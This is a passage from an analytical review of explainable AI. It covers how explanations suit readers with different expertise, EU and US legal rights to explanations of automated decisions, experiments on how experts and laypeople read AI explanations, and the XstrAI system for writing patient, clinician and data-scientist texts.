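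This radiologist is an expert in the second row and close to a novice in the first. They will immediately understand an explanation that refers to the upper part of the left lung, but not one that refers to the network's ninth layer. If a bank's model refuses them a loan, the relevant field is lending, where their 20 years with scanners are of little use.

People can also apply what they learned in one context to another. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical staff asked for an "AI primer". But because the staff had worked with other clinical technology, they already expected the software to make mistakes and could suggest cases to test it on.

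The framework treats goals separately. Suresh and colleagues list seven that explanations might serve in the short term:

- finding and fixing a model's errors
- complying with rules
- deciding how to act on a prediction
- justifying that action to somebody else
- finding out how one's own data are used
- learning about the field
- contesting a decision

None of these belongs to a single role. Patients may notice errors that a developer would miss, and lawyers or activists may contest a decision about someone else.

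If people's goals vary independently of their knowledge, what counts as a complete explanation should vary with those goals. A regulator studying why applicants from one district do badly needs to know the social background, such as redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, often because of the residents' race. But an applicant with a week to correct an error in a credit file mostly needs to know which entry is wrong. Suresh and colleagues consider an explanation of a loan model incomplete if it omits the social background, and that is too strict as a general rule.

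Suresh and colleagues tested the framework by classifying the audiences and goals in 58 papers, each read by at least two of them. Practical skill in machine learning came up in 23 papers, and formal knowledge of the social setting in only four. Fixing a model and justifying a decision each came up in 21, compared with seven for contesting a decision and six for finding out how one's data is used. Papers on these last two goals mostly argued that the law should protect them, and few offered methods for meeting them.

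These counts show that the framework can describe the literature and expose gaps in it, but not that a hospital would write better explanations after filling in all nine boxes. Suresh and colleagues found personal knowledge hard to specify even on paper. The framework also has no separate category for what people have the power to do. A developer and an outside validator may have the same training and both want fewer errors, but only the developer can retrain the model, so advice about retraining is useful to only one of them.

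Suresh and colleagues deliberately left out the goal of persuading the user, because it belongs to the company that deploys the model and not to the person reading the explanation. But in practice, persuasion is one of the main reasons companies explain their models.

### What practitioners report

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, health care and transport. Most were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. Hong and colleagues sort the people involved with a model into three roles, though one person can hold all three: builders, consumers and "breakers", who know enough about the field, the product or the law to find a model's faults.

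Much of the explaining happened before a model was built. One data scientist in finance began projects by going through the possible variables with the client and asking which ones the client thought drove the outcome. In heavily regulated industries, some builders worked with auditors on a document explaining what each feature meant and why using it was legal. An engineer at a large bank said that involving the compliance team this early made it easier to win their trust later.

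Once they had a model, builders often ranked its features by importance and showed the ranking to colleagues. One consultant found that the most important features were usually banal, and that clients only started to see something new that they might be able to influence at the fifth or sixth. A chart of the top three would have left that out. Builders were uneasy about post hoc methods. One complained that LIME, a program that explains single predictions, gave very different results from run to run. SHAP was more consistent, but this builder still regarded its output as an estimate.

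The hardest part was often working out what other people didn't know, a difficulty two of the practitioners called the "curse of knowledge". A data scientist in health care needed several discussions with doctors to learn that they always looked at the same five things. A ranking of 200 features was no use to them, and neither was a list of the top ten if they couldn't act on them. At banks, the sales staff were often more curious about a refusal than the customer was, because they hoped to turn it into an approval.

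Some users wanted guarantees about the model instead of explanations of single predictions. According to the head of a machine-learning team, people wanted to know, for example, that a higher test score would never count against an applicant. Attributions for one applicant can't establish this, because it concerns the whole model.

A doctor who also builds models was reluctant to show explanations to medical staff, fearing that they would mistake the features for causes. The doctor dropped this objection after deciding that clinicians already know that a fast heart rate is usually a sign of disease and that slowing it doesn't cure the disease. That may well be true of heart rates, but it is less reassuring about features whose role is unfamiliar. The causal misreadings that Sarpong and Commey list came from published work by researchers who presumably knew their fields.

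Hong and colleagues conclude that people in an organisation negotiate interpretability over the life of a model. They found that it builds trust between colleagues as well as trust in the model. One data scientist gave internal auditors plots they could show their own superiors, and over time gained more freedom in choosing models. Some practitioners implied that merely including an explanation reassured people, because it signalled diligence. This calls for caution, because an explanation can reassure people who have learned nothing from it. A design manager in the study similarly worried that people come to trust AI because everyone around them seems to.

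The researchers found their interviewees through acquaintances and referrals. Most were builders, and none were refused applicants. The study is therefore better evidence of what builders hear from doctors and bank staff than of what those groups need. Suresh and colleagues cite another interview study from 2020, by Umang Bhatt and colleagues, which suggests that this skew towards builders reflects a wider pattern. Many organisations said they wanted to explain their models to users, but in practice only developers used the explanations.

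### Detail and gist

In the report behind NIST's definitions, Broniatowski offers a psychological explanation for why experts, such as the doctors who wanted five facts instead of 200, might ask for less information. It relies on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store information in more than one form at once. Someone who reads that the chance of rain is 6.1342% remembers something like the number (the "verbatim" form) and also what it means to them, perhaps "basically no chance of rain" (the "gist").

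According to the theory, people generally prefer to decide using the least precise information that still makes the distinction they need. The simplest gists are categories, such as some risk or no risk. If both options carry some risk, people rank them by which carries more. They turn to exact numbers only if the ranking isn't enough to choose between the options.

Broniatowski applies this to an imagined system that advises doctors on antibiotics for sore throats and similar infections. The system estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and recommends no antibiotics. A detailed explanation would list the patient's symptoms, their coefficients and the sum. The gist would be that antibiotics almost certainly wouldn't help, might have unpleasant side effects and could harm other people by encouraging resistance. A doctor could weigh those points against what they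 know about the patient, and might still prescribe antibiotics if the patient were especially vulnerable to bacteria.

Research on fuzzy-trace theory has found that experts rely on gist more than novices do when they work in their own field, because they are better at picking out what matters and ignoring the rest. They therefore don't necessarily want more detail than other audiences. Experienced doctors, for example, may treat a very sick patient because a bacterial infection is possible, without calculating how likely it is. An expert's gist contains knowledge that the number lacks, and two people can draw different gists from the same figure. A meteorologist who sees signs of a cold front in the model behind the 6% forecast may decide that rain is a real possibility.

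Another of Broniatowski's examples shows why experts still need access to the details. Four hypothetical models look for malicious accounts on a social network, and one has a precision of 1.000, meaning that every account it flags is malicious. A novice would choose it. An expert's gist would be that it is "too good to be true" and probably catches only a handful of accounts. That suspicion is reasonable, but checking it requires a second exact number, the model's recall, which is the share of malicious accounts that it finds. The same table gives the recall as 0.716, so the model catches nearly three quarters of them and this particular suspicion is unfounded.

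Some people prefer precision. Broniatowski notes that people who are good with numbers may rely on more exact information because they can process it, and that some people enjoy mental effort. Purpose matters too, since a developer looking for a bug needs the full mechanism. The theory's claim about experts applies only within their own field, so a radiologist who can get the gist of a scan at a glance can't do the same with a table of network weights.

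Most of the evidence comes from research on medical and other risky choices, and Broniatowski cites only preliminary data on the distinction between explaining and interpreting a model's output. The evidence is still enough to reject the rule that readers with more expertise need more detail. A better starting point is to give the gist first, in the terms of the reader's own field, and keep the details where the reader can find them.

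### One prediction, three explanations

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 27% chance of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. The average estimate is 12%. The model, the patient and all the figures here are invented. Four attributions make up the difference of 15 percentage points:

- long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) of 44 mmol/mol, which is raised but below the threshold for diabetes: +9
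- body mass index (BMI) of 31: +5
- takes blood-pressure tablets: +3
- exercises four hours a week: −2

A data scientist checking the model could receive this:

> The model predicts a risk of 27% for this patient, compared with a mean prediction of 12%. The interventional Shapley values are +9 percentage points for HbA1c, +5 for BMI, +3 for blood-pressure medication and −2 for exercise, calculated using a reference sample of 1,000 training patients. BMI and medication are correlated, and medication is a single yes-or-no feature covering all types of drug.

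For the clinician, the same prediction might read:

> This patient's estimated ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes is 27%, more than double the average. The main reason is the raised HbA1c, followed by weight. Taking blood-pressure tablets also raised the estimate, but the model's inputs do not include which drug the patient takes. They also leave out family history and steroid treatment.

And for the patient:

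> Out of 100 people with an estimate like yours, we would expect about 27 to develop type 2 diabetes in the next ten years and 73 not to. This is not a diagnosis. Your estimate is above average mainly because of your blood sugar and partly because of your weight. Please keep taking your blood-pressure tablets. The calculation takes them into account, but it cannot show whether they affect your risk. Your doctor can tell you what would help lower your risk.

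| Audience | Keeps | Drops | Must not imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Exact values, the method and the reference sample | What the patient should do | That the attributions are causal effects, or that they show the prediction is right |
| Clinician | The risk, the main factors in order, and what the model doesn't know | The kind of Shapley value and the size of each attribution | That a lower BMI would cut the risk by 5 points, or that the model has considered everything in the patient's notes |
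| Patient | The risk as a number of people, the main reasons and the next step | Exercise, the average and all the attribution figures | That diabetes is certain, or that the tablets are to blame |

The tablets are the most dangerous item, because a patient who saw "medication: +3" on a bar chart might stop taking them. They probably raise the estimate because people who take them have high blood pressure, which often goes along with diabetes. But some blood-pressure drugs can raise blood sugar slightly, so the patient's version shouldn't promise that the tablets have no effect. The clinician can look up the drug. A shorter version for the patient could leave the tablets out, but the patient might then find the full list in the medical record without a warning.

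Similarly, there are good reasons to advise this patient to lose weight, but they come from trials of diet and exercise, not from the +5.

The patient's version contains a warning that the data scientist doesn't need, so it is more than a simplified copy of the data scientist's version. Its statement of the risk also relies on someone having checked that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 27% of patients who get this estimate do develop diabetes. The clinician's version has fewer figures than the data scientist's, even though the clinician knows far more about diabetes. For a patient who is a diabetes specialist, the clinician's version would probably be better, perhaps with the advice about what to do next added.

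### Explanations the law requires

People refused credit by an automated system often have a legal right to an explanation like this, while patients normally depend on their doctor's goodwill for one.

The leading European case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the proceedings, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also supplied a score that suggested her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

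A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK was entitled to. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data led to the same value. So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score.

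The Vienna court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company can't meet this duty just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, and the court reasoned that people can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for those decisions. A system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

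The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the lender's refused applicant that the score would have been high enough without the missed payment. CK might have found such an explanation harder to act on, since the expert's examples of the data used were date of birth, address and sex. People who learn that they would have passed if they were ten years older can't change their age, but they could use the information to contest the decision as discriminatory. The judges were mainly concerned with the right to contest decisions.

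The ruling does more to help customers understand an explanation than to help them check it. CK could understand a counterfactual without knowing whether it was true, and she had good reason to doubt what the company told her. The expert's list would have helped her check, but few phone customers could use it. The judgment's rules on trade secrets partly solve this problem. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A regulator can thus examine the formula while the customer gets a plain account of it, but the judgment provides for this only where the company claims that the information is protected.

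The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the European leasing association Leaseurope, confirms that assessing people's creditworthiness is on that list. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

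Article 13 of the Act has a different audience, the deployer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limitations. A bank that buys a scoring system, for example, needs this information before it can explain a refusal.

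The dates for these two duties no longer match. Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in June and signed in July, postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change Article 86's starting date, which still appears to be the general one of 2 August 2026. On paper, then, a refused applicant can already demand an explanation from a bank, even though the bank has no right yet to the information it needs from its supplier.

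The applicant may also have to wait. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, the exemption means that someone refused a loan in 2028 on the basis of an unchanged model from 2026 would have no claim under Article 86 and would have to rely on the GDPR instead.

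The United States has a narrower duty that applies whether or not a lender uses AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, partly to protect applicants against discrimination. Broniatowski quotes Regulation B, which implements the Act and requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders can keep the notice short because they need to give only the principal reasons, but they can't cite a plausible reason that played no part in the decision or say only that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary doesn't require them to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

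Choosing the principal reasons takes more thought than the rule suggests, even with a simple model, because they can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. In the lender's scoring rule, the refused applicant lost 10 points for a missed payment and 6 for debts, while an income of $40,000 added 20. On those figures, the reasons are the missed payment and then the debts. But suppose the average applicant earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and has missed 0.4 payments. Relative to that average, the refused applicant lost 6 points for the missed payment, 5 for income and only 2 for debts, so income replaces debts as the second reason. Under the official commentary, a lender may compare the applicant with the average applicant or with applicants who only just qualified.

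Either notice would point to something that could help. Earning $12,000 more or paying off all $15,000 of debt would have raised the score to the 60 points needed. A US notice need not include either figure, but the kind of counterfactual the EU judges suggested would show the applicant how much of a change would have been enough.

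## Do experts and non-experts respond differently to explanations?

Interviews can show what people want from an explanation, but experiments are needed to find out what they do with it. Most experiments on expertise compare people with and without knowledge of either the subject or AI, and these two kinds of knowledge have different effects.

### Correct and incorrect explanations of birds

Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds from photographs with an AI's help. They classed participants as experts or non-experts using a short identification test rather than self-ratings. The 83 experts averaged 84% on it, and the 53 non-experts averaged 39%.

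For each of 12 birds, participants named the bird, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six, and half of the explanations in each set of six were incorrect. For some participants the explanation was a sentence about the bird's colours and markings, and for others it was the three training photos that the model treated as most similar.

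Participants answered twice, so the researchers could see who changed their minds and whether they should have. Experts who started with the right answer were more likely than non-experts to keep it when the AI was wrong. When participants started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, a correct explanation made non-experts more likely to switch but had little effect on experts. For neutrally worded explanations with photos, the regression coefficient for a correct explanation was 1.02 among non-experts and 1.02 − 1.04 = −0.02 among experts. The gap between the groups was about as large with sentences, though it only just reached statistical significance. Adding words such as "definitely" or "might be" had no clear effect.

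Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise the bird study as showing that incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Non-experts probably depend more on the explanation because they know less about birds.

However, "correct" here means only that the explanation matched the species the AI had named. A sentence had to fit a description of that species, and all three photos in a set had to show it. Neither criterion tests whether the explanation is faithful to the model. For example, when the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, the three most similar photos all showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers classed that explanation as incorrect, although it may have described the model accurately and it showed the right species. The photos had no labels, so only someone who knew warblers could have used them to spot the mistake.

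The researchers also picked examples so that the AI was wrong half the time, although it was right on 1,609 of 1,864 test photos (86%) of these bird families. The study therefore shows how people react to the AI's errors but doesn't measure how often those errors would mislead them in practice.

An earlier experiment found almost no difference between skill levels. In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021), people who had failed to match a bird to another of the same species tried again with highlights derived from an AI. Each of three skill groups corrected between 53% and 55% of its mistakes. But the highlights only showed people where to look, so experts had no wrong answer from the AI to reject.

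Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Imperfections of XAI* that people's cognitive style also affects how they use different kinds of explanation. Both studies had 136 participants, so they may not be independent.

Morrison and colleagues argue that telling similar birds apart is comparable to reading a medical image, but the clinical studies they cite don't establish whether their bird results also apply to medical images. In Calisto and colleagues' study, radiologists with different amounts of experience classified mammograms and were more likely to follow advice phrased in their own style of communication. But they did not record an answer before seeing the advice, so the study can't show how often it changed their minds. In Du and colleagues' study, clinicians relied on AI to a similar extent whether the explanations used examples or features, though different types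 of practitioner preferred different types of explanation. Morrison and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had examined expertise and the correctness of explanations together.

### People with and without a background in AI

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed three robots to people with and without a background in AI. Each robot had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. A learning algorithm had given every possible action a number for its expected value, and each robot took the action with the highest number. All three therefore made the same moves, but their commentary differed. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only stated what it was doing, and the third displayed the numbers.

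Participants compared the robots on qualities such as intelligence, understandability and friendliness. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was justified, and people with an AI background were more prone to this. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), which covered an early version of the research, reports that this group considered the numbers useful for diagnosing the robot's behaviour even when their meaning was unclear. People without an AI background often took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. Lahaye's lecture slides, *Explainable AI* (2024), quote participants who felt that the numbers had a "mystery and aura of higher intelligence".

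The numbers were faithful, since they determined what the robot did, but they didn't explain why one move was worth more than another. The robot that gave reasons used a method that generates text as if a person had made the move and were thinking aloud, so its reasons need not describe the algorithm. Ehsan and colleagues measured people's impressions of the robots, not whether people could predict the robots' next moves, so the study doesn't show which group understood the robots better.

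Professionals also have trouble with interpretability tools. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) cites Kaur and colleagues, who found widespread misuse of these tools among data scientists, and Collaris and colleagues, who found that practitioners' expectations of local feature importance did not always match the assumptions behind the methods.

Training changes what people notice. Ehsan and colleagues describe fieldwork in which business analysts judged a model's overall performance by its accuracy score, while data scientists used the score to think about different types of error. The data scientists had this advantage because they knew what an accuracy score measures. A data scientist who doesn't know how a particular explanation method works has no such advantage, and may be less likely than a non-expert to ask how it works.

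### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan and colleagues wanted to know what people do when an explanation doesn't answer their question. They began with interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning but had applied for a credit card before. A neural network scored applications for a higher credit limit, and an applicant called Alex had scored 31. Participants saw three explanations of that score, one at a time:

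- **Feature importance:** a chart of SHAP values, showing how much each feature had raised or lowered Alex's score.
- **A counterfactual:** the smallest changes that would give Alex a score of 50.
- **A what-if plot:** a curve for each feature, showing how Alex's score would change if that feature varied and the others stayed the same. The technical name is individual conditional expectation.

For each explanation they answered the same four questions, and no explanation could answer all four:

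| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | What-if plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on Alex's score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did this feature raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would increasing this feature raise the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

Participants generally got the answerable questions right. When the explanation didn't contain the answer, they seldom noticed, and worked one out from their own assumptions about the explanation. Four of the nine used the feature-importance chart to decide whether a feature's value should go up or down. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and Alex should increase them. In the lender's scoring rule, this reasoning would lead the refused applicant to borrow more, which would lower the score further,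 because the applicant's debts had lowered it by being above average.

With the counterfactual, seven participants assumed that the features Alex needed to change were the ones that had mattered most. With the what-if plot, all nine judged a feature's importance by the shape or steepness of its curve. But a steep curve shows what would happen if the feature changed, not what it has already contributed. If an applicant has exactly average income, income makes no difference to their result relative to the average applicant's, however steep the curve. All nine also assumed that Alex's curves would apply to other applicants.

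All nine participants in Xuan and colleagues' study added up the effects of changing several features in the what-if plots, and the researchers too easily assume that the plots can answer questions about combined changes. Adding the effects works when the model is a sum of separate terms, like the lender's rule. In a neural network, the effect of changing one feature may depend on another, and curves that vary one feature at a time can't show this.

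The researchers then put all three explanations, which together contained every answer, on one screen. This didn't reliably help. People tended to choose a favourite explanation and use it for everything. One participant had ranked the features from the what-if plot, saw that the feature-importance chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the plot could be used for ranking. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation had much the same result. It gave people the missing information but didn't tell them why they had been wrong to look for it in the first explanation.

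Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that adds this correction. It works out what the user wants to know and checks this against a list of what the displayed explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why and offers one that can. A language model handles the conversation, but ordinary software calculates the explanations, so the model doesn't invent the figures.

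To test it, Xuan and colleagues ran an online experiment and analysed the answers of 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Half of them saw feature-importance charts and half saw what-if plots. Within each half, some had only the explanation and a short note, some had a chatbot that told them about its limits, and some had the full Navigator. Users of either chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Six of the questions had no answer in the explanation, and the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People gave that response this often:

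| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot that explained the limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| What-if plot | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Accuracy also rose with the Navigator on the four questions where "cannot tell" was the wrong answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature importance and by 13.4 percentage points for what-if plots. Someone who always answered "cannot tell" would have scored 100% on the other six questions but zero on these four. So people seem to have learned the limits of the explanations, rather than just to answer "cannot tell" more often, though they were tested only a few minutes after the conversation.

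People using the Navigator were still wrong on more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The online experiment also had no group whose chatbot gave other explanations without mentioning limits, because the interviews had suggested that this wouldn't work, but nine interviews are thin evidence for leaving that group out. Although people using the Navigator did much better, they didn't find the explanations significantly easier to understand, so asking them whether the explanations were clear would have missed most of the improvement.

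### Generic statements of results

Readers also go beyond the evidence when there is no model to explain. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied generics, which are statements about a whole category that don't specify how many of its members they apply to. "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" is a generic because it could refer to some or all statins, and to some or all patients.

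The study compared 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, with 240 people who had postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Both groups read 18 one-sentence conclusions from research in those two fields. Some participants saw a given conclusion as a generic, others saw it in the past tense ("reduced"), and the rest saw it with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use or share it.

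Compared with laypeople, psychologists thought the generics applied less widely, by 0.32 points, and so did biomedical researchers, by 0.48 points. Both groups also found them less credible, by a little over 0.2 points. Peters and colleagues put the same questions 50 times each to two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which newer models have since replaced. The chatbots rated the generics as broader than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points, and as much more credible, by 1.05 and 0.69 points.

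The exact wording mattered more to experts than to laypeople. Changing a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of breadth by 0.49 points more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' by 0.24 points more. Experts might be thought to read generics narrowly because they silently add the usual qualifications, but then the wording should matter less to them. Peters and colleagues conclude that experts are alert to overgeneralisation in their own fields. Putting a conclusion in the past tense may therefore not stop lay readers from applying it too widely.

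They also argue that knowledge of the particular field matters, rather than scientific education in general, because experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. The evidence for this is weak, since there were only 20 scientists from other fields and their estimate for breadth was 0.23 points below that of laypeople, a difference in the same direction as the psychologists'. The study also doesn't establish which ratings were right. Some of the 18 conclusions may well apply very widely, in which case the laypeople could be closer to the truth.

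### What expertise protects against

The experiments suggest that knowing a subject helps people resist false or exaggerated claims about it. The bird experts were better at rejecting wrong identifications, and the psychologists and biomedical researchers were more cautious about sweeping conclusions. Knowing about AI doesn't seem to give the same protection against misreading explanations of AI, probably because a birdwatcher can check the AI's answer against the bird in the photo, while a data scientist looking at a SHAP chart has nothing to check it against without running further tests on the model.

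This would also explain why familiar-looking explanations can mislead experts. A doctor can judge whether high blood sugar is a plausible reason to predict diabetes, but the model may have based its prediction on something else. The doctor's knowledge helps with domain interpretability, but much less with checking whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

Studies of trust conflict more clearly. According to Morrison and colleagues, one experiment on AI-supported chess found that expertise reduced trust, while a study in manufacturing found that more experienced practitioners were more accepting of explanations. Some of the conflict may arise because researchers measure different outcomes, such as whether people trust a system, whether they change their answers, how intelligent they rate a robot and whether they know what a chart can show. Expertise could easily raise one of these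 and lower another. A chess expert who trusts a good program less may also make worse use of it.

None of these experiments compared people by both kinds of knowledge at once, so we can't tell from them whether a radiologist would benefit more from a course on explanation methods than from another year of reading scans. But they show that "expert" is too vague a label for deciding what an explanation should include.

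### How XstrAI writes for three audiences

If people with different knowledge make different mistakes, writing a separate explanation for each group might help. Doing this by hand for every prediction would take too long, so researchers have turned to language models. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system called XstrAI that writes for patients, clinicians and data scientists. It keeps the evidence fixed and varies only the text:

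1. Software records everything relevant to one prediction on an "explanation card". This includes the person's data, the model's output, the SHAP values, the meaning of each feature and limits on what the text may claim. All three audiences get text based on the same card.
2. A language model called the Framer plans the text for one audience. It chooses the order of the features, the tone, the level of detail and any warnings.
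3. Another, the Narrator, writes the text from the card and the plan. The card limits what the text can claim, and the plan determines how to put it.
4. A third, the Reviewer, checks the draft against the card. It looks for invented facts, wrong directions or sizes of influence, claims about causes or diagnosis, medical advice, and language unsuited to the audience. It can send the draft back to the Framer, the Narrator or both, up to twice.

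In one stroke case, a draft for the patient listed all the main features under a heading about why the model had made a positive prediction, but two of them, hypertension and gender, had lowered the prediction. The Reviewer caught the mistake and asked the Narrator to separate the features that raised the prediction from those that lowered it.

Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on predictions of diabetes and stroke from two public datasets and compared it with 11 alternatives. Two of these used a simple prompt to ask a language model, either Qwen or Gemma, for a general explanation. Six also named the audience in the prompt, one for each combination of model and audience. Two more produced general explanations and added a reviewer, and one of these also checked the text's format and content automatically.

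The last was Explingo, an earlier system in which one language model writes an explanation and another grades it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Explingo rewrites any text whose average grade is too low, but gives every reader the same version. Musicco and colleagues rebuilt it with Qwen and Gemma in place of the original's OpenAI models. Their version's texts averaged 38 words, compared with 151 to 232 for XstrAI, depending on the audience.

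### What the model judges preferred

Most of the evaluation relied on three other language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. They first had to match XstrAI's three texts to their intended audiences, and they did so correctly in all 208 test cases. They then ranked the texts from all the systems for each audience:

| Audience | XstrAI's place | Closest competitors | Agreement among judges (diabetes, stroke) |
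|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | First | Prompts that named the patient | 0.87, 0.82 |
| Clinician | First | A general prompt with Gemma | 0.34, 0.45 |
| Data scientist | Third | Both prompts that named the data scientist came out ahead | 0.90, 0.86 |

A score of 1 on this measure means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Musicco and colleagues treat 0.80 as the threshold for reliability. They estimate that XstrAI's patient and clinician texts would each beat the runner-up about 85% of the time.

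Simpler prompting did best for data scientists, probably because they want all the numbers and a single prompt can easily ask for them. The result for clinicians is harder to interpret. Musicco and colleagues emphasise that XstrAI had its largest lead there, but the judges also disagreed most about the clinician texts. Musicco and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable clinical styles, which is possible, but the judges may also have had no clear idea of what clinicians want. The text in second place was written for no particular audience, so telling a model to write for a clinician improved the ranking less than not specifying an audience. That doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that adapting to the audience is necessary.

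Explingo was among the weakest systems overall and did best with patients. The comparison is a little unfair, because the judges ranked texts by how well they suited an audience and Explingo doesn't adapt its texts to an audience. When a language model checked whether the texts kept the direction of each feature's influence, Explingo scored 0.999 out of 1.

XstrAI's clinician and data scientist texts scored 1.00 on the same check, but its patient texts scored 0.70. The simple prompts that named the patient scored 0.99. A cruder check based on set phrases gave all the patient texts low scores, between 0.34 and 0.56, so it doesn't help to compare them. XstrAI's patient texts may have lost points for leaving some directions unclear rather than reversing them. Either way, the patient texts that the judges liked best were worse at telling patients whether a factor had raised or lowered the prediction.

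### What people thought

The only human evidence is a survey of 15 people, five for each audience. The "patients" were laypeople without medical or technical training. Everyone rated six XstrAI texts written for their own group, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Patients | Data scientists | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the factors | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Clear and easy to read | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
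| Useful | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Increased trust | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Clinicians gave the highest ratings, although the model judges disagreed about the texts they read. But with five people in each group, one unusual participant could shift an average considerably. Nobody rated texts from Explingo or the simple prompts, or read a text meant for another audience, so the survey can't show that people prefer XstrAI's texts or that tailoring helped. It also measured whether people felt they understood the texts without testing their understanding, and in the credit study, people could read a chart easily and still draw the wrong conclusions from it.

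Musicco and colleagues describe the survey as preliminary. A fairer test of tailoring would give some patients the patient version and others the clinician version, and ask both groups what the prediction does and doesn't show. The evidence so far shows that language models can write recognisably different texts for different audiences, and that other language models often rate those texts favourably.

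### How tailored text goes wrong

One kind of failure is a reversed direction, as in the draft about stroke. Another is causal wording, such as telling patients that their tablets raised their risk when they raised only the estimate. XstrAI's Reviewer is supposed to reject causal claims, but the order of the features can also suggest them. In the patient texts, the system moved features that a person might be able to change, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.62 places and the others down by 0.31. Musicco and colleagues regard this as a reasonable adaptation to patients, but a patient who sees weight near the top of the list may well take it for a main cause.

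A third failure is that language models can add a plausible reason that isn't in the evidence, and fluent prose makes the addition harder to notice. Checking each draft against a card should catch many such additions, though the checker is also a language model and can make mistakes. Language models may also overgeneralize. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a finding in the generics study, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its responses, compared with 6% of the people who picked an option. A model that turns "this patient's blood sugar raised the estimate" into "high blood sugar raises the risk of stroke" has replaced a statement about one prediction with a general medical claim.

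Even a perfectly faithful text can mislead if the evidence on the card doesn't mean what readers think. Before training the stroke model, Musicco and colleagues discarded most of the records of people who hadn't had a stroke, so that strokes made up about half of the data instead of about 5%. This is a common way to help a model learn about rare events, but it inflates the predicted probabilities. If the model were otherwise well calibrated, an output of 60% would correspond to a risk of only about 7% among the original records:

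odds in the original records = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.08, which is a probability of about 7%

No amount of care with the wording will tell a patient this unless somebody corrects the probability or adds a warning to the card.

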